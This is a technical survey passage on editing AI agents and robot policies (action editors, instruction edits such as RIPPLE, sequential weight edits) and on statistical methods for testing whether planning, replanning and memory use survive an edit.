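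Success on those tasks rose from 23.3% to between 50.0% and 57.6%, depending on how the researchers limited the corrections. Part of this gain may come from the setup, because the policy normally carries out eight actions before planning again, and in that mode it reached 41.2% without an editor. The results with editors were 8.8 to 16.4 percentage points above that figure.

The number of training tasks mattered a great deal. For the editor with a hard limit on each correction, the results on the 18 new tasks were:

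| Training tasks | Episodes fixed | Episodes broken | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 22.8% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 15.8% | 16.5% | 23.1% |
| 112 | 36.8% | 10.2% | 50.0% |

The editor trained on two tasks succeeded in 93.5% of episodes on those tasks but ruined performance on almost all others. With a different policy and simulator, an editor trained on four tasks raised success on them from 74.6% to 84.1% but lowered it on 12 others from 71.0% to 25.2%. A narrow action editor can therefore disrupt other tasks far more than the weight edits for the cube or the bell do, because it adjusts the actions at every step and has no gate.

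The strength of an action editor is easy to adjust. If the policy plans the actions $B$ and the editor proposes $A$, the robot can carry out $B + \alpha(A-B)$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 restores the original policy. Setting it to 0.5 raised success for all three versions of the 112-task editor. In the version with the hard limit, success rose from 49.3% to 58.3% and the share of broken episodes fell from 11.5% to 5.6%.

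Giving the editor the wrong instruction changed the success rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, so the editor seems to correct how the arm moves regardless of the instruction. Huang and colleagues didn't test misread instructions, but an editor like this would probably help more when a gripper stops short of a bell than when a robot misreads an instruction and puts the wrong object in the bowl.

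## Adding an edit to an agent that already carries others

Most experiments so far have tested one edit on an agent with no others. A delivery robot that has been in service for a year may carry dozens of corrections, and a new one can fail because of an old one. Suppose the robot wastes two minutes on each round wavering between the two stairwells to the third floor. An instruction to ignore either stairwell would save those two minutes, but if the robot is given one instruction to ignore the east stairwell and another to ignore the west, it can't reach the third floor.

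### The marginal effect of an edit

Mao and colleagues, a team at Amazon, define the value of an edit $a$ relative to the sequence of edits $P$ that the agent already carries:

$$\Delta(a \mid P) = V(\pi_0 \oplus P \oplus a) - V(\pi_0 \oplus P).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the unedited agent, $\oplus$ adds edits in order, and $V$ is the average score on a set of tasks. The marginal effect of the instruction about the west stairwell is two minutes saved if $P$ is empty, and a failed delivery if $P$ contains the instruction about the east stairwell. The order can matter too, because a later instruction may override or narrow an earlier one.

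Testing every combination takes too long. RIPPLE (September 2026) uses a library of 23 instructions, which allows 212,520 ordered sequences of four, and each sequence would need new runs. The method therefore adds one instruction at a time.

### How RIPPLE chooses an edit

The agent's task is to repair a workflow, a file that lists the steps of an automated process such as greeting a caller and transferring the call. The result has to do what the user requested, and a validation service has to accept it. The reward is

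$$R = 0.3\,S + 0.3\,C + 0.2\,SC + 0.1\,E - 0.1\,K,$$

where $S$ is 1 if the workflow passes validation and 0 otherwise, $C$ is its similarity to the correct workflow, $E$ is lower when the agent makes unnecessary changes, and $K$ is the cost of the run. RIPPLE changes only the agent's standing instructions:

1. Diagnose the failure. The agent attempts each of 35 training tasks three times. RIPPLE takes the 15 tasks with the most variable rewards and applies fixed rules to the log of the worst attempt at each. The rules sort failures into six families, such as wrong tool use or an incomplete workflow. If several apply, the earliest cause comes first.
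2. Choose the segment. Each kind of failure points to one of the seven segments of the instructions, and RIPPLE looks up a prewritten correction for that segment.
3. Rank the candidates on the starting agent. RIPPLE adds each correction by itself to the same agent, drops those that don't raise the average training reward, and sorts the rest by their gain.
4. Replay. Going down the list, RIPPLE adds each candidate on top of the edits accepted so far and runs the agent on up to 16 replay tasks. It keeps the candidate if the reward falls by no more than 0.05 and correctness by no more than 0.10.

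The thresholds allow small losses because a good edit can look slightly harmful by chance in so few runs. The separate threshold for correctness is meant to catch edits that raise the reward while making the workflow less correct. It never changed the outcome in 20 recorded decisions, because all seven rejected candidates also failed on reward, two of them on reward alone and five on both.

### A helpful instruction that became harmful

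One candidate told the agent to look up resources, such as the destination of a transferred call, only when the request introduced new ones. The agent was to keep existing identifiers that appeared valid. Added to the starting agent, this rule raised the training reward by 0.0465, so it went on to replay. By then the agent carried four other instructions:

| Replay tasks | Four earlier edits | With the lookup rule added | Change |
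|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.4426 | 0.2170 | −0.2257 |
| Correctness | 0.7761 | 0.6543 | −0.1218 |
| Passed validation | 35.4% | 0% | −35.4 points |

RIPPLE rejected the rule. Mao and colleagues traced the failure to a conflict with one of the four earlier instructions, which required the agent to find the real identifier of every resource before filling in a field. The lookup rule made an exception for identifiers already in the damaged file. Some of these looked plausible but were out of date, and the agent now kept them without checking. The workflows then failed when the agent tried to publish them.

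This conflict probably explains only part of the collapse. Another version of RIPPLE accepted both instructions, and its agent passed validation on 76.1% of held-out runs. A version without the replay step kept all five instructions plus a sixth, and still reached 71.8%. The collapse may therefore also depend on the order of the instructions or on the replay tasks. The gain of 0.0465 and the loss of 0.2257 come from different sets of tasks, and the team didn't measure the lookup rule alone on the replay tasks.

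### Held-out gains and puzzling ablations

The final test used 39 tasks from four workflow families absent from training and replay. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent's model, the share of runs that passed validation rose from 54.7% to 77.8%. It rose from 37.6% to 44.4% with Gemma 3 12B and from 24.8% to 31.6% with Ministral 3 14B. Correctness changed by less than one percentage point with all three models. For Ministral, no candidate raised the training reward, so the researchers skipped that requirement and relied on replay.

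They also compared several versions of the method on Haiku. In the table, "refreshed" means that the replay tasks included recent failures, and "balanced" means that each family of workflows counted equally:

| Version | Instructions kept | Passed validation | Correctness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0 | 54.7% | 74.9% | 0.525 |
| Refreshed, unbalanced | 4 | 77.8% | 75.7% | 0.644 |
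| Fixed, balanced | 4 | 76.1% | 77.9% | 0.639 |
| Refreshed, balanced | 4 | 69.2% | 76.8% | 0.599 |
| The same, after a second round | 6 | 64.1% | 74.3% | 0.571 |
| No replay step | 6 | 71.8% | 75.6% | 0.613 |

Without the replay step, validation success was 6.0 points lower than the best version's, 4.3 points lower than the second best's, and 2.6 points higher than that of the third, which served as the reference for the ablations. These results don't establish that replay improves the final agent, even though it caught the lookup rule. The headline figure of 77.8% is the best of five versions on the same 39 tasks, so it is probably slightly too high.

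A second round of edits lowered the agent's validation success on the held-out tasks by 5.1 points, even though both new instructions had passed replay.

Small permitted losses can also add up. In the sequence that led to the lookup rule, the first instruction raised the replay reward from 0.431 to 0.503. The next three lowered it to 0.496, 0.456 and 0.443. Each loss was within the limit of 0.05, but together they came to 0.060. On the held-out tasks, the reward was 0.625 for an agent with only the first instruction and 0.599 for the agent with all four. An engineer could prevent this by also comparing each candidate with the best agent so far and rejecting it if the total loss is too large.

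### Other acceptance rules

A stricter rule can require an improvement and separately limit the damage. Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, maintain a small library of written skills that a language model can add to, modify or prune. They test each change on up to 18 tasks that the agent previously failed and 18 that it previously passed. $F$ is the number of formerly failed tasks that now succeed, and $R$ is the number of formerly passed tasks that now fail. A fresh run with the current library gives the baselines $F_0$ and $R_0$. The change has to satisfy

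$$(F-F_0) - (R-R_0) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad R \le R_0.$$

An edit that fixes five tasks and breaks two would meet the first condition but not the second. An edit that breaks one task and repairs another that used to pass could still be accepted, because the rule only counts failures.

On a benchmark of electronic health record tasks, this raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 40.6% to 88.8%. Without the second condition, it reached 81.8%. Accepting every proposed edit gave 63.5% with four proposals per batch and 40.1% with one, which is no better than having no skills. Running all the tests but then choosing an edit at random gave 67.2%, so the gain came from using the test results.

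*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) guards against accepting an edit because of a lucky test score. It runs the current and edited agents on the same tasks and ignores those on which both succeed or both fail. A running score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 whenever only the edited agent succeeds and by 0.5 whenever only the current one does. The rule accepts the edit if the score reaches 20. Eight wins with no losses are enough, but one loss raises the requirement to ten. An edit that doesn't help has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

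ZayxShawn tested the common practice of keeping any change that raises the score on a small test set. In runs with no large improvement to find, small language models accepted 13 to 21 changes to their instructions per run, and 72% to 100% of these did not help on fresh tasks. With PACE, the models accepted fewer than one change per run. The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so 100 useless candidates could still lead to about five bad edits. PACE can also miss modest improvements. When the available gain was about 0.18, it captured 0.14.

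*Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses test results to train the editor, a 9-billion-parameter model that writes patches to the code around an agent. The model's reward for each patch is the average change in outcome over a batch of tasks, including those that succeeded before the patch. Average success on three benchmarks rose from 44.3% to 53.6%. A patch that breaks some tasks can still receive a positive reward if it fixes enough others. Each patch starts from the original code, so the experiment doesn't test how successive patches interact.

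### Thousands of edits to a model's weights

Weight edits can interfere with each other even when their facts are unrelated, because each new correction also partly applies to the keys of earlier edits. After thousands of edits, this interference can erase earlier facts and damage the model's general abilities.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, compared three ways to make a long sequence of edits, and proved an upper limit on the size of the weights for each:

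- MEMIT, in its usual form, protects a sample of the model's original knowledge but not its earlier edits. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits.
- AlphaEdit also protects the keys of earlier edits. For this kind of method the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of edits.
- The new method updates the weights so that they always equal the result of making all the edits at once. The limit stays constant.

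For the third method, let $k_i$ be the key of edit $i$ and $r_i$ the change it needs in the original layer's output. After $j$ edits, the weights are

$$W_j = W_0 + N_j M_j^{-1}, \quad N_j = r_1k_1^\top + \dots + r_jk_j^\top, \quad M_j = \lambda C + k_1k_1^\top + \dots + k_jk_j^\top.$$

$W_0$ holds the original weights, $C$ comes from the protected keys as in ROME's formula, and a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to old knowledge relative to new facts. The equality is exact only if the keys and required changes stay fixed, and they don't when an edit in one layer changes the inputs to the next.

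When edits were applied to Llama-3-8B one at a time, MEMIT and AlphaEdit had both failed by 2,000 edits, while the new method kept working through 10,000. On Qwen3-8B, the new method's success rate fell from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. But by then the model gave the new answer to only 49.0% of rephrased questions.

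Grouping the edits lets some older methods last longer. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, made 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100 and measured edit success on two sets of factual questions:

| Method | ZsRE | UltraEditBench |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1% | 4.5% |
| RLEdit (2025) | 91.1% | 83.4% |
| UltraEdit (2025) | 90.1% | 85.7% |
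| StableEdit (2026) | 90.6% | 88.9% |

AlphaEdit did well on ZsRE with one model but scored 0% on both sets with another, Mistral-7B, so the number of edits a method can handle varies with the model. The last three methods rescale each correction using running statistics from earlier ones. An early edit can therefore help a later one by giving the editor more data to estimate the right scale. Ma and colleagues found that the second half of a sequence of edits went better after the first half than without it.

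StableEdit, the paper's own method, still had a success rate of 72.4% on Llama after 500,000 edits. The tests of general ability stopped at 30,000 edits and covered only basic language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. StableEdit was also much less accurate on multi-hop questions, which test an edit's intended consequences, than on direct questions. After 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B, it scored 78.9% on direct questions and 37.2% on multi-hop questions, compared with 39.1% and 29.9% for a version of the method whose edits had almost no effect.

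These papers also use "locality" or "specificity" for something other than the locality score. An unedited model would score 100% on a measure of unchanged answers, but Llama scored 38.9% on ZsRE's measure before any edits. StableEdit raised that to 48.2%, so some unrelated answers must have changed, apparently for the better.

Harder tests can show damage much earlier. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's instruction-following score fell from 67.3% after 20 successive edits to 59.2% after 40. Some newer work tests a wider range of abilities. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) includes mathematics and programming over 10,000 edits, and reports that AlphaEdit starts well but falls behind later. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports stable scores on general knowledge and school mathematics after 3,000 edits. None of these tests has an agent carry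 out a long task.

If a robot's weights need regular corrections, an engineer should keep the original weights and a list of every edit. This also makes it easier to remove a correction. When the east door opens again, the engineer can remove the closed-door edit's terms from the sums $N_j$ and $M_j$ and recompute the weights. If the keys and required changes are fixed, the result is the same as if the edit had never been made. Adding a new edit for "the door is open" would leave the old one in place and increase the number of edits in the model.

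## Testing whether planning survived

Asking the delivery robot about the east door takes a second, but running enough rounds to find out whether it can still plan may take days. It makes sense to run the quick tests first and the slow ones only if the edit passes. The engineer has to decide what the edit should change before running any tests, because otherwise they can't tell a sensible new route from damage.

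### A list of intended consequences

The engineer should write down the intended consequences before making the edit. Once the results are in, it is too easy to find a reason why an unexpected detour was sensible. For a locked east door, the list might begin like this:

| Situation | Route before the edit | Route after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Third floor, starting near the east stairwell | East stairwell | West stairwell |
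| Third floor, starting near the west stairwell | West stairwell | No change |
| Room next to the east door | East corridor | No change |
| Third floor, west stairwell closed | East stairwell | Lift |

The first and last rows measure whether the intended consequences follow, and the other two measure leakage. In a large building, an ordinary route-finding program with a correct map could fill in the table. When several routes are equally good, the engineer can check whether the parcel arrives on time rather than which route it takes.

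The list should include consequences several steps removed from the edit, since agents miss these most often. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) tests whether memory systems find the stored facts that a change affects. A language model that revised the memory from the full history scored 64.2 for facts one step away and 25.7 for facts three or more steps away. (The score drops both for missed facts and for false alarms.)

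Rules can generate part of the list. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) does this for edited facts, using rules such as the one that spouses typically have the same citizenship. Because such rules can have exceptions, someone should check the results.

Past runs can supply the test cases where nothing should change. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) turns an agent's earlier successes and failures into permanent checks for each of its written skills, which adds about 14% to the running cost. The checks protect only the inputs they cover, and they give no guarantee when the agent rewrites several skills at once.

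### A test in five stages

| Stage | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Next output on the target | An edit that did not take effect | Any change elsewhere |
| 2. Recorded decisions, replayed offline | Changed actions in familiar situations | Situations that only the edited agent reaches |
| 3. Full episodes | Loops and errors that build on each other | Plans that fail when something changes |
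| 4. Episodes that force a new plan | Trouble with replanning | Effects on later tasks |
| 5. Later tasks that reuse memory | Errors that the agent saves and retrieves | Effects that appear only after more tasks |

The next output is worth checking because an edit that fails there rarely deserves further testing. But a change can look unimportant at one step and still determine the rest of the run. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) measured this in *Bridge Evidence* for documents that a search agent read. They gave a model each document by itself to see whether it improved the answer, then deleted the document from the agent's run and replayed everything that followed.

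The two measures were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026 over 23,322 observations. For example, when the question was about the party of Hawaii's sixth governor, one passage gave only her name. That didn't answer the question, but the agent needed the name for its next search. Some of the measured effects may be run-to-run variation, since even a small change after a deletion counted as an effect.

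Replaying recorded decisions removes most of that variation, because the agent receives the same inputs before and after the edit. After changing a robot policy's word vectors, Zhang and colleagues replayed 22 saved inputs that the edit should not have affected, and every planned action was the same as before the edit. Replay is therefore a good test for leakage in familiar situations.

A good replay result can be misleading. One early version of an edit brought the robot's planned actions for "activate the cooktop" much closer to those for the standard instruction than the final version did, but it did not perform best in full episodes. The recorded decisions should also include the start of the task, because that is where the output-head edit to $\pi_{0.5}$ caused the damage.

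Full episodes show how one bad step affects the next. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) studied a 27-billion-parameter language model that carried out household tasks in a text environment and edited its own weights. The unedited agent wasted nearly half of its steps by reaching the 512-token limit before it named an action. It wasted 27% of the steps that followed a normal step, but 80% of those that followed six or more wasted steps in a row. One reason is that the end of each cut-off reply went into the agent's history, which made the next reply more likely to run over too.

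The engineer can test replanning by changing something partway through, such as moving the recipient to another office. Both agents should also run without the disruption. Suppose the unedited robot completes 90% of ordinary rounds and 70% of disrupted ones, while the edited robot completes 88% and 50%. The edit then lowers completion by 2 percentage points in ordinary rounds and 20 in disrupted ones. The additional 18 points come from trouble with the new plan. Measuring this extra loss takes about twice as many pairs in each condition as measuring a simple difference of the same size.

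The disruptions should include one in which the edited fact matters. If the west stairwell closes while the robot is on its way there, it should take the lift and not return to the locked east door. Starting both agents from the same saved state just before the disruption is also useful, since otherwise they may already be in different parts of the building.

The last stage is a series of tasks in which the agent keeps its memory. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) uses linked tasks and distinguishes correcting a solution during a task from learning something that helps later. For example, a robot that reaches the third floor after two wrong turns has completed the task, but it may have saved both turns as part of the route.

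A later task may fail because of the stored memory or by chance. To separate the two, *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examines 76 programming tasks that agents solved in all three runs without memory. It attributes a failure to memory only if a stored item visibly shaped the wrong decision, which happened in 115 runs across five memory systems. Direct questions about the memory should also leave it unchanged, as the read-only probes in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) do, because the test could otherwise affect later tasks.

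### Paired evaluation

Some episodes are easy for any agent and others are nearly impossible, so the edited and unedited agents should start from the same states with the same random seeds. An episode is fixed if only the edited agent completes it and broken if only the unedited agent does. If $b$ of $n$ episodes are fixed and $c$ are broken, the edit changes the success rate by $(b-c)/n$.

The exact McNemar test calculates how often a difference at least this large would arise by chance. It uses only pairs in which one agent succeeds and the other fails. If the edit has no effect, each agent is equally likely to be the one that succeeds.

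The three-cube stacking edit in *Distilling Instructions into Weights* fixed 17 episodes and broke 13 out of 64. Thirty coin tosses have $2^{30} = 1{,}073{,}741{,}824$ possible sequences, of which 313,889,477 have 13 or fewer heads. Doubling their share, because 13 or fewer tails would be just as extreme, gives

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{13}\binom{30}{i}\Big(\frac{1}{2}\Big)^{30} = 2 \times \frac{313{,}889{,}477}{1{,}073{,}741{,}824} = 0.585.$$

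An edit with no effect would therefore produce a split at least this uneven in 58% of such experiments. With 30 episodes that the edit fixed or broke, the split must be at least 21 to 9 for $p$ to fall below 0.05.

The pairs being compared have to be independent. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) warns that several seeds on one task may not count as independent pairs, because the same feature of the task can affect all of them. Fan and colleagues avoided this by running 48 seeds per task, averaging the results, and comparing the averages across tasks. Their edit fixed 15.5% of episodes and broke 11.9%, a net gain of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.2). When tasks in a series share memory, the whole series should likewise count as one observation.

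Engineers also need held-out starts, which nobody uses while developing the edit. Suppose an engineer tries ten useless edits on 32 pairs each, with a fresh run of the unedited agent every time. If about 30% of pairs disagree by chance, the best of the ten will typically look about 15 percentage points better than no edit. The engineer should therefore settle on a final version before running the held-out starts. *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (2026) does this in its tests of policy repairs, using 5,000 held-out episodes only once, after selecting a repair.

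Each test of an edit also has to include a new run of the unedited agent. In Abbas and Seraj's held-out runs, the unedited agent's success rate on the cube and banana task ranged from 8% to 21%, so comparing a new edit with an old baseline could have shown a gain or loss that the edit didn't cause. They also alternated which policy ran first, in case conditions changed during the test.

It is best to decide in advance how to count technical failures. When Zhang and colleagues reran crashed simulations in one set of practice runs, an edit fixed 25 episodes and broke 5. Counting the crashes as failures instead changed the figures to 34 and 16.

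### How much outcomes vary without an edit

Runs from the same start can end differently. When Abbas and Seraj ran one edited policy twice, the outcome differed in 18 of 64 pairs. After an edit that changed a single weight and had almost no effect on performance, 70 of 192 outcomes differed. Overall, about a third of paired outcomes flipped. In a companion study, rerunning the unedited policy on a block-stacking task turned 17 failures into successes and 20 successes into failures.

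On a task that involved placing a butter box on a raisin box, the unedited policy succeeded in 14 of 16 episodes on the first run and 8 of the same 16 on the second. Six episodes went from success to failure and none went the other way, so the McNemar test gives $p = 2 \times (1/2)^6 = 0.031$. That is significant by the usual standard, even though the policy had not changed. An engineer who had edited the policy between the runs would probably have blamed the edit for the drop.

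Tiny differences in the simulation may be enough to cause this. Zhang and colleagues found that the first camera images of two paired episodes could differ in up to 16 color values, each by the smallest possible amount, even though the robot's state and the policy's random noise matched. A small difference in an early action can then lead to a different grasp.

Results can also depend on the seed. One edit fixed 14 practice episodes and broke none with one seed, but fixed 2 and broke 4 with another. Testing many starts with a single seed would not have revealed this difference.

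### How many episodes "no harm" needs

If a share $q$ of pairs disagree, the smallest difference that $n$ pairs can detect with 80% power is approximately

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}.$$

Eighty percent power means that the test detects a true difference of this size four times out of five. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. The table gives this limit for $q = 0.3$, roughly what Abbas and Seraj measured, and for a noisier policy:

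| Pairs | Limit with $q = 0.3$ | Limit with $q = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 27 points | 31 points |
| 64 | 19 points | 22 points |
| 128 | 14 points | 16 points |
| 256 | 10 points | 11 points |

An edit that broke one round in ten would therefore usually pass a test with 64 pairs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, gives a similar figure of 57 pairs for a 20-point difference. It also quotes a robotics team warning that many papers in the field may be measuring noise.

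A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no effect, and they may also be compatible with serious harm. For the stacking edit, which fixed 17 episodes and broke 13, an approximate 95% interval for the change in success runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 23. A one-weight edit to the gripper fixed 37 episodes and broke 37 over 240 pairs, leaving each policy with 117 successes, but the interval still ran from −7.1 to +7.1 points.

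To claim "no harm", the engineer has to choose the largest acceptable loss before the test and then show that the whole interval lies above it. If the edit truly has no effect on the success rate, the number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of showing this is

$$n = \frac{7.85\,q}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is now the largest acceptable loss:

| Largest acceptable loss | Pairs needed with $q = 0.3$ | Pairs needed with $q = 0.1$ |
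|---|---|---|
| 10 points | About 240 | About 80 |
| 5 points | About 940 | About 310 |
| 2 points | About 5,900 | About 2,000 |
| 1 point | About 23,500 | About 7,900 |

*PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, gives 600 to 1,500 as the number of runs needed to detect a 5-point difference when policies disagree on 10% to 25% of pairs. The formula gives about 310 to 780 pairs, so the two agree if *PhAIL* counts both policies' runs. For most robot policies, a claim of "no harm" to within 5 points requires around 1,000 pairs. These should cover many different tasks, because a thousand runs of one task are weak evidence of performance on the others.

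Smaller tests can still help filter edits. Fan and colleagues' household agent kept an edit only if it reduced wasted steps on 256 reserved tasks without clearly reducing the share of completed tasks. The check on wasted steps worked well, with a drop of 6.3 points on the reserved tasks and 6.4 in the much larger final test. The check on completed tasks gave weak protection against harmful edits. If 27% of outcomes differed between the original and edited agents, as in the final test, comparing them on 256 tasks would miss a true 5-point drop in completed tasks about two times out of three.

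The structure of an edit sometimes gives stronger evidence that planning survived than any number of test episodes. The word-vector edit, for example, only needs testing on instructions that contain an edited word.

### Tests at several horizons

An edit can look harmless on short tasks because its damage builds up over many steps. Suppose an edit adds a 0.1% chance per step of a fatal mistake to runs that the unedited agent would complete. Those runs would then fail about 1% of the time at 10 steps, 10% at 100 steps and 39% at 500 steps. With 256 pairs and the noise of the robot study, an engineer would almost certainly miss the 1% loss, probably detect the 10% loss, and almost certainly detect the 39% loss.

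How the loss changes with task length can also suggest its cause. If the robot loses two minutes at one door, the delay should be about the same on short and long rounds. If the loss grows with the number of steps, the edit is probably affecting decisions throughout the run. The tasks compared should differ in length but otherwise be similar, since long rounds may also have more doors, more recipients and more chances to get lost.

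The engineer can get some of this information without running new episodes, by checking the same episodes at several time limits. The edited household agent completed 40.0% of its tasks within 40 steps, compared with 36.5% for the unedited agent. Within 50 steps, the figures were 45.2% and 41.6%. The lead appeared by the fifteenth step and lasted to the end. These results don't show how the edited agent would perform on tasks that need 200 steps, so the engineer also needs to test longer tasks.

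For an agent that searches through imagined rollouts, at least one test should require planning beyond the end of a rollout.

### Switching the edit off

If the edited robot behaves differently an hour later, the edit may still be changing its decisions, or it may have changed only one decision whose effects persist through the robot's position, notes or recurrent state. The engineer can separate these causes by switching the edit off right after the step it targets and comparing the rest of the run with a run where the edit stays on.

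This design builds on counterfactual branching, in which researchers restore a saved state and change one thing, but it is not an established benchmark. The simulator in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) can save and restore a state exactly, so two runs can share the same past. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes several ways to change an agent's run at one step, including swapping the model from that step onward. Switching an edit off does this by replacing the edited model with the original.

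In the patched ten-cell corridor, for example, the unedited agent has a return of 0.430, and the patched agent, which steps left every time it reaches cell 5, has a return of 0. If the engineer switches the patch off after the first step left, the agent walks from cell 4 to the exit and gets $0.9^{10} = 0.349$. The remaining loss of 0.082 comes from the agent's changed position. The other 0.349 of the patched agent's loss occurs only if the patch stays on. The performance difference lemma divided the loss into these same two parts.

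With memory, the comparison needs another run. Suppose the edit makes the robot turn west at a junction, where it also writes a note about the east door. The engineer saves the state just before the turn and runs 100 rounds in each of four ways (the numbers are invented):

| Edit at the turn | Edit afterward | Note after the turn | Rounds finished on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Unedited robot's | 40 |
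| On | On | Edited robot's | 80 |
| On | Off | Edited robot's | 65 |
| On | Off | Unedited robot's | 45 |

The edit raises the number of successful rounds by 40. After the edit is switched off, 25 of these remain, so the other 15 depend on leaving it on. Replacing the note removes another 20, which leaves 5 that depend on the robot's position and recurrent state. If the position and the note were each enough to keep the robot on the right route, replacing only the note would seem to have no effect. The engineer should therefore also give the edited robot's note to an unedited robot, much as *When Errors Become Memories* introduced an error through one pathway at a time.

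The fourth run replaces the note because deleting it would also remove information the robot needs. *StateWise* (2026) changed one memory record in each of 150 cases. Agents got the outcome right 80.7% of the time with the correct record and 45.3% with no record.

A language model also stores intermediate results for text it has already read. After switching off an edit, the engineer has to run that text through the original weights again, or the stored results will keep part of the edit active. But if the engineer wants to measure the effect of an edited recurrent state, they should leave that state as it is.

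Random variation is a problem here too. Shah notes that rerunning an agent from an early step also resamples all its later decisions, so even an irrelevant step can seem to matter. The engineer therefore needs to run each branch repeatedly and include a control branch that restores the saved state and changes nothing. The method also needs a clear target step, and an edit that adjusts every action doesn't have one.

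If a large effect remains, rolling back a harmful edit may not be enough, because restoring the old weights won't repair the notes the robot wrote while the edit was active.

### What existing benchmarks test

As of early December 2026, no established benchmark seems to make a local edit to an agent and then test its long-horizon planning, including forced replanning and later use of memory. Existing benchmarks cover parts of this.

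Studies of weight edits mostly test short outputs. *WeightBench* includes repairs to failing control policies, but it measures collateral damage as a drop in scores on held-out benchmarks such as MMLU. A 10% drop on those benchmarks lowers an edit's score by 20%. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) runs edited small language models on hidden tests. *ScEdit* (2025) comes somewhat closer to planning because it assesses knowledge edits with scripts, but a model can write a good procedure and still fail to carry it out.

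Benchmarks with longer tasks usually don't include a deliberate edit. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests household agents over long periods in which objects move and old information becomes wrong. The agents had trouble turning long-term memory into plans. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tests whether the lessons that agents write for themselves help on new tasks, survive later updates and change when a rule becomes outdated. The LoCA test examines a local change and its distant consequences, but the agent learns about the change from experience rather than through an edit.

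Tests of memory have a similar gap. *Harness the Memory* (2026) found no benchmark in its main suite that requires an agent to delete something on instruction, and none designed so that later sessions depend on memory the agent wrote itself. *StateWise* tests how one altered record affects an agent's actions, so it is a useful starting point for testing edits to stored memory.

The household experiment by Fan and colleagues, with thousands of paired episodes of up to 50 steps, is probably the closest to a long-horizon test of an edited agent. But its tasks are separate, and nothing changes partway through to force a new plan. To test the delivery robot fully, an engineer would have to add such changes and link the rounds through the robot's memory.
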